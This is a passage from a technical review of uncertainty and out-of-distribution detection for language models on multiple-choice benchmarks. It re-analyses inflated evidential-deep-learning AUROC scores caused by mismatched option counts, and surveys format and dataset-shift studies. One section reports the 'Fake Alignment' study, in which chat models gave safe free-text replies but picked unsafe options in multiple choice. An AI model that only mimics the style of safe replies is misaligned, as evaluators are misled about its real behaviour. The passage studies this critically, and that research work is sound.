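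The setting probably mattered less in the other two projects, because their ARC results do not depend on K/S. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration on ARC, and *C-LoRA* reports calibration error on it (10.1% on ARC-Challenge and 6.4% on ARC-Easy for one version of its method). A fifth letter could still take some probability from the real options and change the calibration figures, but McNamara did not measure this.

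An unused option affects EDL more than an ordinary softmax because step 3 adds 1 to each option's evidence. Suppose the model gives "E" a logit of −5 on the spoon question. In a softmax, that adds 0.007 to a total of 67.4, and B's probability stays at 0.81. In EDL, "E" gets almost no evidence but still has an α of 1.01. S rises to 13.78, B's expected probability falls from 0.39 to 0.36, and vacuity rises from 0.31 to 0.36. This may be why ordinary fine-tuning scored only 0.58 on ARC-Easy under the same five-letter setting, while the evidential methods scored much higher.

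### Matched and mismatched expansion

A larger K changes every vacuity, but it changes AUROC only if it changes the order of the scores. McNamara proves two propositions that separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

The first concerns matched expansion, in which the scorer adds m options with zero evidence to every question, ID and OOD alike. Each new option has an α of 1, so S becomes S + m. Since S = K/u, the new vacuity is

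u′ = (K + m) / (S + m) = u(K + m) / (K + mu)

Its derivative with respect to u is K(K + m)/(K + mu)², which is always positive, so the change preserves the ranking of questions by vacuity. The same formula applies to both groups, so the ranking of the pooled scores doesn't change, and neither do AUROC and AUPR.

The second proposition concerns a mismatch. Suppose the scorer leaves S alone and replaces K with a larger number for OOD questions only. Then

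u′ = K_OOD / S = (K_OOD / K_ID) · (K_ID / S) = (K_OOD / K_ID) · u

Going from four options to five multiplies every OOD score by 5/4 and doesn't change the ID scores.

For example, if three ID questions have vacuities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and three OOD questions have vacuities of 0.33, 0.38 and 0.48, the OOD question has the higher score in four of the nine ID-OOD pairs. AUROC is therefore 0.444, slightly worse than chance. Multiplying the OOD scores by 5/4, without changing the model's answers or evidence, gives 0.41, 0.475 and 0.60. The OOD question then has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, and AUROC rises to 0.778.

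If one zero-evidence option is added to each of the same six questions, the first proposition gives vacuities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.56 for the ID questions and 0.38, 0.43 and 0.54 for the OOD questions. The OOD question again has the higher vacuity in four of the nine ID-OOD pairs.

Multiplying one group's vacuities by 5/4 raises AUROC more when the vacuities are tightly clustered. Suppose the logarithm of vacuity follows the same normal distribution in both groups, with standard deviation s. The true AUROC is 0.5, but the multiplication raises it to Φ(ln 1.25 / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. That is 0.62 for s = 0.5, 0.85 for s = 0.15 and 0.98 for s = 0.08, so a detector whose scores barely vary can look almost perfect. AUROC has less room to rise if the two groups are already far apart.

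McNamara also tested expansion on real predictions, using standard EDL with OBQA and ARC-Challenge. With four options in both sets, the AUROC was 0.581. Adding zero-evidence options to ARC-Challenge alone raised it to 0.851 with five options and 0.926 with eight. Adding them to both sets left it at 0.581 at every count up to eight.

### The corrected scores

The table gives the AUROC of vacuity for each Llama3-8B model. "Five" and "four" are the number of options over which the code scored the OOD questions. OBQA always had four options.

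| Method | OOD set | A, five | A, four | B, five | B, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EDL | ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.840 | 0.494 |
| Standard EDL | ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.859 | 0.581 |
| Standard EDL | CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.845 | 0.593 |
| Standard EDL | MMLU mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.898 |
| IB-EDL | ARC-Easy | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.972 | 0.545 |
| IB-EDL | ARC-Challenge | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.976 | 0.631 |
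| IB-EDL | CommonsenseQA | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.962 | 0.687 |
| IB-EDL | MMLU mathematics | 0.979 | 0.865 | 0.939 | 0.723 |

The five-option results for mathematics are an experiment by McNamara. Earlier work had scored those questions correctly.

The two implementations produce the mismatch in different ways. In Implementation A, the fifth option's evidence is whatever the model assigns to the letter "E", so S changes from question to question. For ARC and mathematics, Implementation B changes only the numerator of K/S, as in the second proposition. The inflation on ARC is about the same in both implementations.

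With mismatched option counts, ARC-Easy seemed at least as easy to detect as mathematics when the model used IB-EDL in Implementation B (0.972 against 0.939). With four options for both, the scores fell to 0.545 for ARC-Easy and 0.723 for mathematics. The correction restores the order found in the other studies, in which a change of subject is easier to detect than a change of question collection. The mismatch had hidden the difference between near and far sets by inflating the scores of the near sets most.

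AUPR fell even more sharply. For IB-EDL on ARC-Easy in Implementation B, it dropped from 0.952 to 0.207, where chance is 0.180.

With the corrected scores, vacuity also had little advantage over maximum probability, a simpler detector. It never led by more than 0.03 across all eight combinations of method and OOD set, in both implementations. With IB-EDL on mathematics it did worse, scoring 0.865 against 0.914 in Implementation A and 0.723 against 0.870 in Implementation B.

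### Why normalized entropy is not a cure

Entropy also tends to rise with the number of options, K. A common correction is to divide it by its maximum, log₂ K, which gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1. This corrects the scale but doesn't remove a spurious option from the probabilities.

Suppose a model has evidence of 36 for one option and none for the other three. The α values are 37, 1, 1 and 1, and S is 40. The entropy is 0.503 bits, and dividing by 2 gives 0.252. If the code adds a fifth option with no evidence, S becomes 41, the entropy rises to 0.656 bits, and dividing by log₂ 5 gives 0.283. The normalized score rises by 12%, compared with 22% for vacuity, so an OOD question scored this way would still get a higher uncertainty score than an identical ID question. A fifth option with no evidence can also lower normalized entropy. On the spoon question, where the evidence is more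 evenly spread, it falls from 0.96 to 0.93.

In Implementation A, normalized entropy had an AUROC of 0.906 for IB-EDL on ARC-Easy with the mismatch and 0.595 without it. Normalizing therefore did not remove most of the inflation. In Implementation B, the ARC result was the same with and without the mismatch, because the code computed the probabilities over four options in both cases. A researcher who tested only that version might wrongly conclude that normalized entropy is unaffected by the mismatch.

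McNamara points out that the same problem can affect detectors that don't use vacuity. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk trained a model on Amazon reviews with two classes and tested it on Yahoo questions with ten. The maximum entropy is 1 bit for two classes and 3.32 bits for ten, so some of the difference in uncertainty scores between the two datasets may come from the number of classes.

### Five real options and five counted options

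The published evaluation used K = 5 for both ARC and CommonsenseQA. That value was correct for CommonsenseQA, where the mismatch came from comparing it with four-option questions, but ARC's fifth option existed only in the scoring code.

The ARC error is therefore easy to fix. A researcher can score the same questions over four letters and compare the results directly, since nothing else about the test has changed. McNamara's drops of 0.27 to 0.43 in AUROC on ARC measure only the effect of counting a fifth option.

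CommonsenseQA has no equally clean fix. McNamara's four-option version leaves out the questions whose correct answer was E, which cuts the test from about 1,220 questions to about 980, so the drop of 0.22 to 0.34 combines the effect of K with the effect of using different questions. Scoring over four letters also ignores any evidence for the fifth answer, which was part of the original question. The first proposition doesn't apply, because it covers only added options with zero evidence, and a real fifth answer usually has some.

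A high AUROC on CommonsenseQA may reflect a real, if trivial, difference in format, but the extra 0.37 for IB-EDL on ARC-Easy in Implementation A does not reflect any difference between the questions.

### A second model

To check that the effect wasn't specific to Llama3-8B, McNamara repeated Implementation B with the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Its accuracy on OBQA was 93.8% with both methods, compared with about 88% for Llama3-8B. Its AUROCs for vacuity follow.

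| OOD set | Standard EDL, five | Standard EDL, four | IB-EDL, five | IB-EDL, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.985 | 0.406 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.872 | 0.464 | 0.987 | 0.483 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.885 | 0.657 | 0.939 | 0.666 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.945 | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.717 |

The inflation was even larger than for Llama3-8B, reaching 0.579 for IB-EDL on ARC-Easy. The detector had appeared nearly perfect with the mismatch, but its scores on both ARC sets fell below 0.5 after the correction. A later section discusses this result.

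### How firm the corrected numbers are

The drops in AUROC on ARC are more reliable than the corrected values. Each drop comes from scoring one fixed set of predictions in two ways, so randomness in training can't explain it. The corrected values come from a single training run for each method and implementation, and they vary a good deal. For IB-EDL on mathematics, the two implementations give 0.865 and 0.723.

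Part of that variation may come from how the code reads the logits. A program that processes several prompts at once must pad the shorter ones to equal length. If the padding goes at the end, the last position may hold padding instead of the end of the prompt, in which case the logits there don't represent the model's answer. McNamara found that padding could affect the logits and put it on the left in Implementation B. Hardware and numerical precision also differed from Li and colleagues' setup.

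The reproduction matched some published results more closely than others. With five options on ARC-Easy, Implementation A gave an AUROC of 0.961 for IB-EDL, near the published 0.948, but 0.855 for standard EDL, well above the published 0.748.

McNamara argues that the setting leaves the comparisons within each earlier paper intact, because each paper applied it to all its methods. This is plausible for the calibration results but doubtful for the vacuity results, where the mismatch raised the AUROC of IB-EDL more than that of standard EDL on all four OOD sets in both implementations. After the correction, IB-EDL still scores higher on ARC, but by a smaller margin. On CommonsenseQA in Implementation A, the order reverses: IB-EDL scored 0.941 against 0.873 for standard EDL before the correction, and 0.597 against 0.650 after it. This reversal is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from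 single runs and a changed set of questions, and it does not occur in Implementation B.

IB-EDL's published lead over ordinary fine-tuning looks more doubtful. Its corrected AUROC on ARC-Easy in Implementation A is 0.596, and Li and colleagues reported 0.581 for maximum probability after ordinary fine-tuning. The published lead of 0.37 may therefore be only a few hundredths, although the two figures come from different training runs and nobody has re-scored the second over four options.

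None of this affects IB-EDL's calibration results on OBQA, which the code scored correctly. McNamara's own IB-EDL models had calibration errors of 3.1% and 2.8% on that dataset, compared with 4.3% and 4.1% for standard EDL. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) still uses IB-EDL as a calibration baseline.

For future work, McNamara recommends reporting K for both the ID and the OOD set, scoring both sets over the same number of options, and checking the code's option count against every dataset, which would have caught the ARC error. Any comparison with unequal K should count as uninterpretable, even after normalization.

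### Whether vacuity measures ignorance

Matching K makes vacuities comparable, but it doesn't show that they measure what a model doesn't know. McNamara cites *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) for the view that the formula K/S is "somewhat arbitrary" and does not follow from subjective logic, the theory of belief that EDL is based on.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a question is ambiguous, and more training examples can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and should shrink as the training set grows. Vacuity is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty.

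Shen and colleagues worked out what an EDL model would learn with unlimited data and a network able to fit any function. For several common training objectives, the result simplifies to

αᵢ = 1 + ν p(i | x)

where p(i | x) is the true probability of answer i for input x, and ν is a constant that the researcher fixes in advance through the training settings. The probabilities add up to 1, so S = K + ν, and vacuity is K/(K + ν) for every familiar input. With K = 4 and ν = 36, it is 0.10, whether the question is easy or hard and however many examples the model has seen. The squared-error objective in standard EDL has no such simple solution, but its target does not depend on the size of the training set either.

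A real model trained on a few thousand questions won't reach this ideal, so its vacuities will vary, but that variation comes from how training fell short of its target. The formula also doesn't determine the network's output on unfamiliar inputs, which can be arbitrary unless the training data included OOD examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that EDL methods are better understood as OOD detectors than as measures of uncertainty, and that they succeed despite measuring uncertainty poorly. They propose adding uncertainty about the model itself by training a single network to imitate several models fitted to resampled data, which takes more computation.

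Experiments suggest the same. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers and older language models that read text in both directions. It found that the signal in S reflected which classes a model tended to get wrong, and that EDL mixed the two kinds of uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also challenges the epistemic reading. According to Shen and colleagues, it argues that the uncertainty these models learn is inconsistent with a reference distribution.

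Applied work has been slow to respond to the theoretical doubts. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a method for weighing conflicting documents, still treats total evidence as controlling epistemic uncertainty. However, *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which converts ordinary trained models into evidential ones, lists the doubts among its limitations.

McNamara's corrected scores fit the sceptical view. If vacuity captured a kind of ignorance that answer probabilities miss, it should have detected at least some of the OOD sets noticeably better than maximum probability did. With K matched, vacuity didn't do this on any of the four sets for Llama3-8B. This evidence is only indirect, because two scores can have the same AUROC and still rank individual questions differently.

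## Experiments that change one thing at a time

The comparisons so far often change the source, subject and format of the questions together. Other experiments hold two of these fixed and vary the third, but most of them measure accuracy or confidence rather than the detection of unfamiliar questions. Several use photographs or reading passages, so they apply to multiple-choice detectors only by analogy.

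### Adding answer options

Suppose a model has no information about which option is correct and gives each the same probability. Its maximum probability is 1/4 = 0.25 with four options and 1/5 = 0.20 with five, and its entropy rises from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. A detector that used either score would rank every such five-option question as more uncertain than every four-option one. Its AUROC for separating the two formats would be 1, although the model has no information about the answer in either format.

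The effect is weaker when the model knows some answers better than others. If the top option's logit is m higher than each of the others, its probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = e^m / (K − 1)

A fifth option multiplies these odds by 3/4, which lowers their logarithm by 0.29 for any m. The effect on AUROC depends on how widely m varies. If m follows the same normal distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 2 and few values below zero, the fifth option raises AUROC from 0.50 to only about 0.54.

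Probabilities have to change with the number of options, K, but a hidden state has the same number of entries whatever K is. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect of K on hidden states. They took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and added five or ten more wrong answers to each, leaving the question unchanged. They made the new answers by altering existing wrong ones, for example by flipping a sign or changing a unit.

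One measure of sparsity, Top-10% Energy, squares every entry of the hidden state and gives the share of the total that comes from the largest tenth of the squares. If nine of ten entries equal 1 and the other equals 3, the value is 9/18 = 0.5. If all ten are equal, it is 0.1. A higher value means a sparser state, with more of the activity in a few entries. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last hidden state became sparser when the number of answer options rose from 10 to 15, and again from 15 to 20, in nearly all of 14 subjects. Four other models showed the same trend on average.

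The extra answers also made the prompts longer. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues found that longer contexts alone make the last hidden state sparser, but those contexts ran from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, far more than ten short answers add. Length also can't be the only influence, because putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about mangoes gave a Top-10% Energy of 0.82, while a whole sentence about bananas gave 0.67.

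Even if the added options caused the whole effect, it might not help much with single questions. Jin and colleagues describe the trend as noisy for individual examples, and the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy in Qwen2.5-3B was only 0.13 on a large set of mathematics problems.

### Scoring letters or wording

A researcher can also keep the questions and answer options the same but change how the model chooses an option. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two methods on 22 models. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options, and the model's answer is the most probable letter. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option whose wording is the most probable continuation, adjusted for length. The table gives average accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

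| Question set | Cloze | Lettered |
|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 43.9% | 73.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5% | 77.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 62.6% | 89.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.7% | 69.4% |
| MMLU | 40.1% | 63.6% |
| WinoGrande | 65.6% | 58.1% |
| PIQA | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| HellaSwag | 70.8% | 34.4% |

On OBQA, the change of scoring method lowers the score by about 30 points. For comparison, Llama2-7B lost 11 points when Yang and colleagues tuned it on OBQA and tested it on ARC-Challenge. In the last three datasets, the task is to continue or complete a text, and cloze scoring works better. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because language models learn by continuing text. Adding up to ten worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps between the methods but often didn't close them.

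Letter scoring and cloze scoring differ in their prompts as well as their scoring rules, since cloze prompts omit the other options. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without them. An experiment could isolate the effect of the scoring rule by listing the options in both prompts, then scoring the letters in one and the wording of the options in the other.

Reordering the options is a milder change because it keeps the letters, wording and K the same. Lee and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2023) and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) as evidence that order can significantly affect accuracy. Later methods combine a model's answers over several orders, for example by majority vote, and a detector could similarly average its scores. If a question's score varies a lot with the order of its options, that noise will tend to pull AUROC towards 0.5.

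### The prompt around the answer

The instructions in a prompt affect a model's confidence even when its answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five models on four question sets, which gave 20 settings. They kept each model's answer fixed, changed only the prompt, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens. The mean probability was 0.149 when the prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:", and 0.732 when it also asked for a best guess and the chance that the guess was correct. The models had originally produced their answers under this second prompt.

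The change also made the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC for that task rose from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, and rose in all 20 settings. Rescaling can't change AUROC, so the prompt must have changed how the score ranked the answers. Most of the change came from the instruction. When the comparison started from a prompt that asked only for a short guess, the average shift was 0.050.

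In multiple-choice format, the shift averaged 0.043. The simpler prompt in that format already asked for only a letter, which probably explains why the result is so close to 0.050. The expected calibration error of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, still moved by 0.148 on one multiple-choice set and 0.343 on the other.

Kim and Kang studied wrong answers rather than unfamiliar questions, but a shift of 0.04 is larger than any lead vacuity had over maximum probability in McNamara's corrected scores. A researcher who uses one prompt template for OBQA and another for ARC could therefore produce a difference in confidence unrelated to the questions.

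### Safety questions in two formats

A change of format can also alter a conclusion about safety. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) wrote questions about fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and civic virtue, and posed each one to 14 chat models both as an open question and as a choice between safe and unsafe replies. Averaged over the models, 95% of the free-text replies were safe, but the models passed only 51% of the multiple-choice versions. Baichuan2-13B scored 100% in free text and 45% in multiple choice.

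The researchers also put 100 ARC questions into both formats to check that the models could handle multiple choice. Average accuracy was only about five points lower in multiple choice. The researchers concluded that many of the models had memorized the style of a safe reply without learning what makes a reply safe.

Some of the safety gap may come from stricter scoring of the multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each free-text reply once, but they counted a multiple-choice question as passed only if the model chose correctly in every option order they tested. If a question has two options and is shown in both orders, a model that always answers "A" picks the safe reply once and the unsafe reply once, so it fails even though it has no preference for unsafe replies. A model that guesses at random passes such a question 25% of the time.

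Three of the 14 models scored 20% or less. They scored 52% to 71% on the ARC multiple-choice questions, so they did not always choose the same position, but they may have favoured one position more on safety questions. The free-text test was also easier in one respect, because a refusal contains nothing harmful and a model can refuse without judging which of two replies is better. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had the highest multiple-choice score at 96%, had also helped to write the safe options.

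A fine-tuning experiment avoids most of these problems because it compares each model with itself before and after training. The researchers trained two models, ChatGLM2 and MOSS, to answer the open questions with the wording of the safe options. Both then scored 100% in free text. The training hardly carried over to multiple choice, where ChatGLM2 rose from 17% to 29% and MOSS fell from 11% to 7%.

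Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in the opposite direction on knowledge questions in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question. Fine-tuning versions of GLM4 and Llama-3.1 on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy and left consistency across formats largely unchanged.

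Training on all four formats raised the share of questions that GLM4-9B answered correctly in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%, a relative increase of 62%. Among questions it could answer in at least one format, the share it could answer in all four rose by 35% in relative terms. The number of questions it could answer in at least one format must therefore have grown by about 20% (1.62/1.35 = 1.20), which accounts for some of the improvement.

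The four formats also differ in difficulty. Random guessing is right half the time on true-or-false statements and almost never on open questions. A model can also reject a false statement without knowing the right answer. Human annotators judged that 91.7% of the rewrites kept the original answer. Liu and colleagues kept only questions that make sense without their options, which excludes those that most need a list of options.

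Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, so the safety gap they found may be a different size in current models. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training in a single format was still a weakness in somewhat newer models, at least for factual knowledge.

### Rebuilding a test set

The most direct way to change only the dataset is to repeat the original collection procedure and test models on the new data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this for two image datasets. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new version of CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% lower on the new version of ImageNet.

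The best models on the old test sets were still the best on the new ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet. If years of tuning against the old test sets had inflated scores on them, each extra point there should have corresponded to less than a point on the new sets. The paper instead attributes the drops to slightly harder images. Even a carefully repeated procedure may therefore not reproduce the difficulty of the original questions.

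Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. Each item pairs a passage with a question whose answer is a phrase from the passage. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall over words. If the correct answer is "baseball" and a model gives "full baseball team", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 2 × (1/3 × 1)/(1/3 + 1) = 0.5, or 50 points.

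The new set used 48 new Wikipedia articles, passages matched in length to the original, and nearly the same instructions and pay for crowd workers. Across more than 100 models, F1 differed between the old and new sets by 1.5 points on average, and by no more than 2.7 points for 95% of the models.

These experiments probably show the smallest dataset shifts to expect in practice, since the researchers were trying to reproduce the original. OBQA and ARC were collected in quite different ways, so they probably differ much more.

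### Training a classifier to name the dataset

Models can score equally well on two datasets even when the datasets are easy to tell apart. In 2011, Torralba and Efros tested whether datasets can be told apart by training a classifier to identify which one an image came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset".

The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on d, the total variation distance between the collections. If a test contains equal numbers of items from two collections, accuracy is

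a = 1/2 + (TPR − FPR)/2

TPR − FPR is at most d, so d is at least 2a − 1. If accuracy is 90%, d is at least 0.8. Low accuracy doesn't show that d is small, because another classifier might be more accurate.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three large collections of internet images, using a million training images from each. The classifier named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. As a control, they randomly divided a single collection into artificial "datasets". A classifier could then fit the training data only by memorizing individual images, and it failed to do this when there were too many images.

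High accuracy doesn't show that the collections differ in subject matter. In Liu and He's study, a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, while 20 people averaged 45.4% on the same task. This contrast led Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, to look for cues that people can't easily see. They found that typical image sizes differ between collections and that resizing leaves traces of the original size. Classifiers could identify the collection even for computer-generated images with no meaningful content.

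They then grouped images by content, using features from the DINOv2 network and no dataset labels. The groups matched the collections only slightly better than chance. This supports their view that earlier studies exaggerated differences in content, but it doesn't show that the content is the same. Clustering divides images along their largest differences, such as landscapes versus animals, and can miss a smaller difference that a trained classifier would find.

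#### Text collections

Text collections have similar traces. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier on C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three similarly filtered collections of web pages. It identified the correct source for 74.8% of passages, compared with 33.3% by chance. On C4 and FineWeb alone, its accuracy was about 87%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

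Formatting accounted for part of the difference, but no single feature explained all of it. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and extra spaces, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4%. In another test, they had a language model rewrite every passage while keeping its content. Accuracy was 83.2% when they asked it to keep the layout and 66.0% when they asked it to avoid special formatting.

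The classifier learned from 160 million tokens per collection, and the average passage was several hundred tokens long. A similar classifier for OBQA's few thousand short questions would have much less to learn from.

#### Multiple-choice questions about pictures

The closest case to OBQA and ARC is a study of multiple-choice questions about photographs. *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2018) compared two collections, VQA and Visual7W. VQA had 17 wrong answers per question and Visual7W had three, so the researchers sampled three from VQA to match the number of options. They then trained classifiers on different parts of each item to predict which collection it came from.

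| Information available | Accuracy | Smallest possible d |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 52.3% | 0.05 |
| Correct answer | 74.7% | 0.49 |
| Question | 76.3% | 0.53 |
| Wrong answers | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| Question and all answers | 97.5% | 0.95 |

The photographs were almost useless for identifying which dataset an item came from, so the two collections seem to show similar scenes. The wrong answers alone were nearly always enough to identify it. Some of the difference in the questions came from VQA's many yes-or-no items. Removing these lowered accuracy from the question alone from 76.3% to 69.7%, but accuracy from the question and all its answers was still 96.9%.

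Models also performed worse on the collection they had not trained on. With yes-or-no questions removed, a model trained and tested on VQA was right 55.6% of the time, but one trained on Visual7W and tested on VQA was right 28.1% of the time. Accuracy on Visual7W fell from 65.7% to 53.4% when the model was trained on VQA instead. The two collections differ in the kinds of question they contain as well as in their writers, so the drops don't come from writing habits alone.

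Chao and colleagues' result suggests examining the wrong answers in OBQA and ARC, since question writers have great freedom in choosing them. A classifier given only the answer options could measure how well they identify the dataset a question came from. If the classifier could distinguish the datasets but maximum probability could not, the datasets would differ in features that have little effect on the model's confidence.

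### Changing the source text

Miller and colleagues also used their collection procedure on articles from the *New York Times*, posts from the discussion site Reddit, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The format, worker instructions and passage lengths stayed the same. Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the *Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon.

The rebuilt Wikipedia set helps interpret these drops because it shows how much scores change when the source text stays the same. The table gives F1 for three of the models and for the researchers, who answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

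| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

People scored almost the same on the Amazon questions as on the new Wikipedia questions, but every model scored at least ten points lower on the Amazon questions. The Amazon questions therefore aren't much harder in general, and the models' losses seem to come from unfamiliar text. The experiments with OBQA and MMLU did not compare models with people in this way.

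The researchers also checked whether the new sets differed in answer types, sentence structure or the kind of reasoning needed. These differences explained little of the drop. Training on more datasets didn't reliably help either. One model trained on six question sets did better on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained only on SQuAD, but many others trained in the same way were hardly more robust.

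An Amazon review differs from an encyclopedia article in topic, tone, spelling and point of view. The experiment changes all of these together, which fits a broad definition of domain but doesn't isolate the effect of topic. The models also had to find phrases in a passage, so the drops may be larger or smaller on multiple-choice questions.

### Confidence and perplexity on 14 pairs

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tests how well two methods detect out-of-distribution text. One uses the maximum probability from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text classifier, and the other uses the perplexity from a fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model of similar size. Of the 14 dataset pairs, two are semantic shifts (new categories) and 12 are background shifts (a new kind of text).

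The table gives AUROC for both semantic pairs and six of the background pairs. SNLI, MNLI and RTE are datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last column gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the OOD set minus its accuracy on the ID set.

| ID → OOD | Shift | Perplexity | Maximum probability | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories → 36 others | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | Not applicable |
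| Four Wikipedia categories → ten others | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | Not applicable |
| SST-2 → Yelp | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| IMDB → Yelp | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 | −0.1 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | Background | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| SNLI → RTE | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| RTE → SNLI | Background | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
| MNLI → RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

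Maximum probability did better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on every background pair except MNLI → RTE. Across the 12 background pairs, the mean AUROC was 0.88 for perplexity and 0.67 for maximum probability. Maximum probability tended to be weakest where the classifier remained accurate. On SST-2 → Yelp, for example, RoBERTa classified the new reviews slightly better than the old ones, so there was little reason to expect its confidence to fall.

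Two semantic pairs are few to generalize from, so the researchers also varied the size of each kind of shift. For background shift, they added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to film reviews, from Wikipedia for the ID reviews and from online comments for the OOD reviews. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the added text grew longer. For semantic shift, they started with 40 familiar news categories and made them unfamiliar ten at a time. Maximum probability improved as more categories became unfamiliar, but the classifier also had fewer categories to choose among, which could itself affect confidence.

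The comparison between the detectors has a similar problem, because each uses a different network. On IMDB → Yelp, a larger RoBERTa closed the gap with perplexity. Perplexity's advantage on background shifts may therefore depend partly on the size of the classifier.

Perplexity also failed on some artificial test sets. Its AUROC was 0.196 on MNLI items with "and true is true" added five times, because repeated text is easy for language models to predict. Its AUROC was 0.045 on sentence pairs that differed mainly in that one used a word and the other used its opposite. Many multiple-choice questions have options with nearly the same wording, so repetition could lower their perplexity too.

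When the labels are option letters, nearly every change of dataset or subject counts as a background shift. The results on these 14 pairs therefore suggest that perplexity would beat maximum probability when a model tuned on OBQA is tested on ARC. But perplexity did poorly on the near subjects in Salimbeni and colleagues' medical experiment, so this prediction needs a direct test.

### Varying source, subject and format together

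None of these experiments varies dataset, domain and task format independently on multiple-choice questions. Jin et al. combine 14 subjects with three option counts, but take every question from one benchmark. Lee et al. and Liu et al. each test several benchmarks in more than one format, but the benchmarks within each study differ in both source and subject.

Separate experiments are not enough if the effect of one factor depends on another. In Lee and colleagues' results, models average 73.5% on OBQA and 34.4% on HellaSwag with lettered scoring, but 43.9% on OBQA and 70.8% on HellaSwag with cloze scoring. The order of OBQA and ARC-Challenge also reverses, although the margins are small enough for sampling error to explain. The effect of a new dataset can therefore depend on the format, and one can't find the joint effect of changing both by adding up the results of two separate tests.

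A small experiment could separately vary who writes the questions, their subject and the number of answer options. Two groups of people, such as teachers and crowd workers, would each write questions on elementary science and on law, with one correct answer and four wrong ones. The researcher would then show each question with either three or four of its wrong answers, which gives eight sets of questions. The researcher could tune a detector on one set and test it on the other seven, of which three differ from the first in one respect, three in two, and one in all three. The same person would write all five options at the outset, so the extra option would not introduce another writer's habits.

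## What a weak result on a near set shows

With the number of options matched, vacuity barely separated ARC-Easy from OBQA. McNamara's four AUROCs for Llama3-8B ran from 0.49 to 0.60. This could be read as evidence that the detector cannot recognise distribution change, because ARC comes from a different distribution than OBQA and a working detector would give its questions higher scores.

The same AUROC could have other explanations. The score might separate OBQA from other sets but not from ARC. It might rank ARC in the wrong direction, or differ so little between OBQA and ARC that the difference shows only across hundreds of questions. The model might also have so little trouble with ARC that no warning is needed. These explanations call for different remedies, and a single AUROC doesn't distinguish them.

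### Overlap on this pair only

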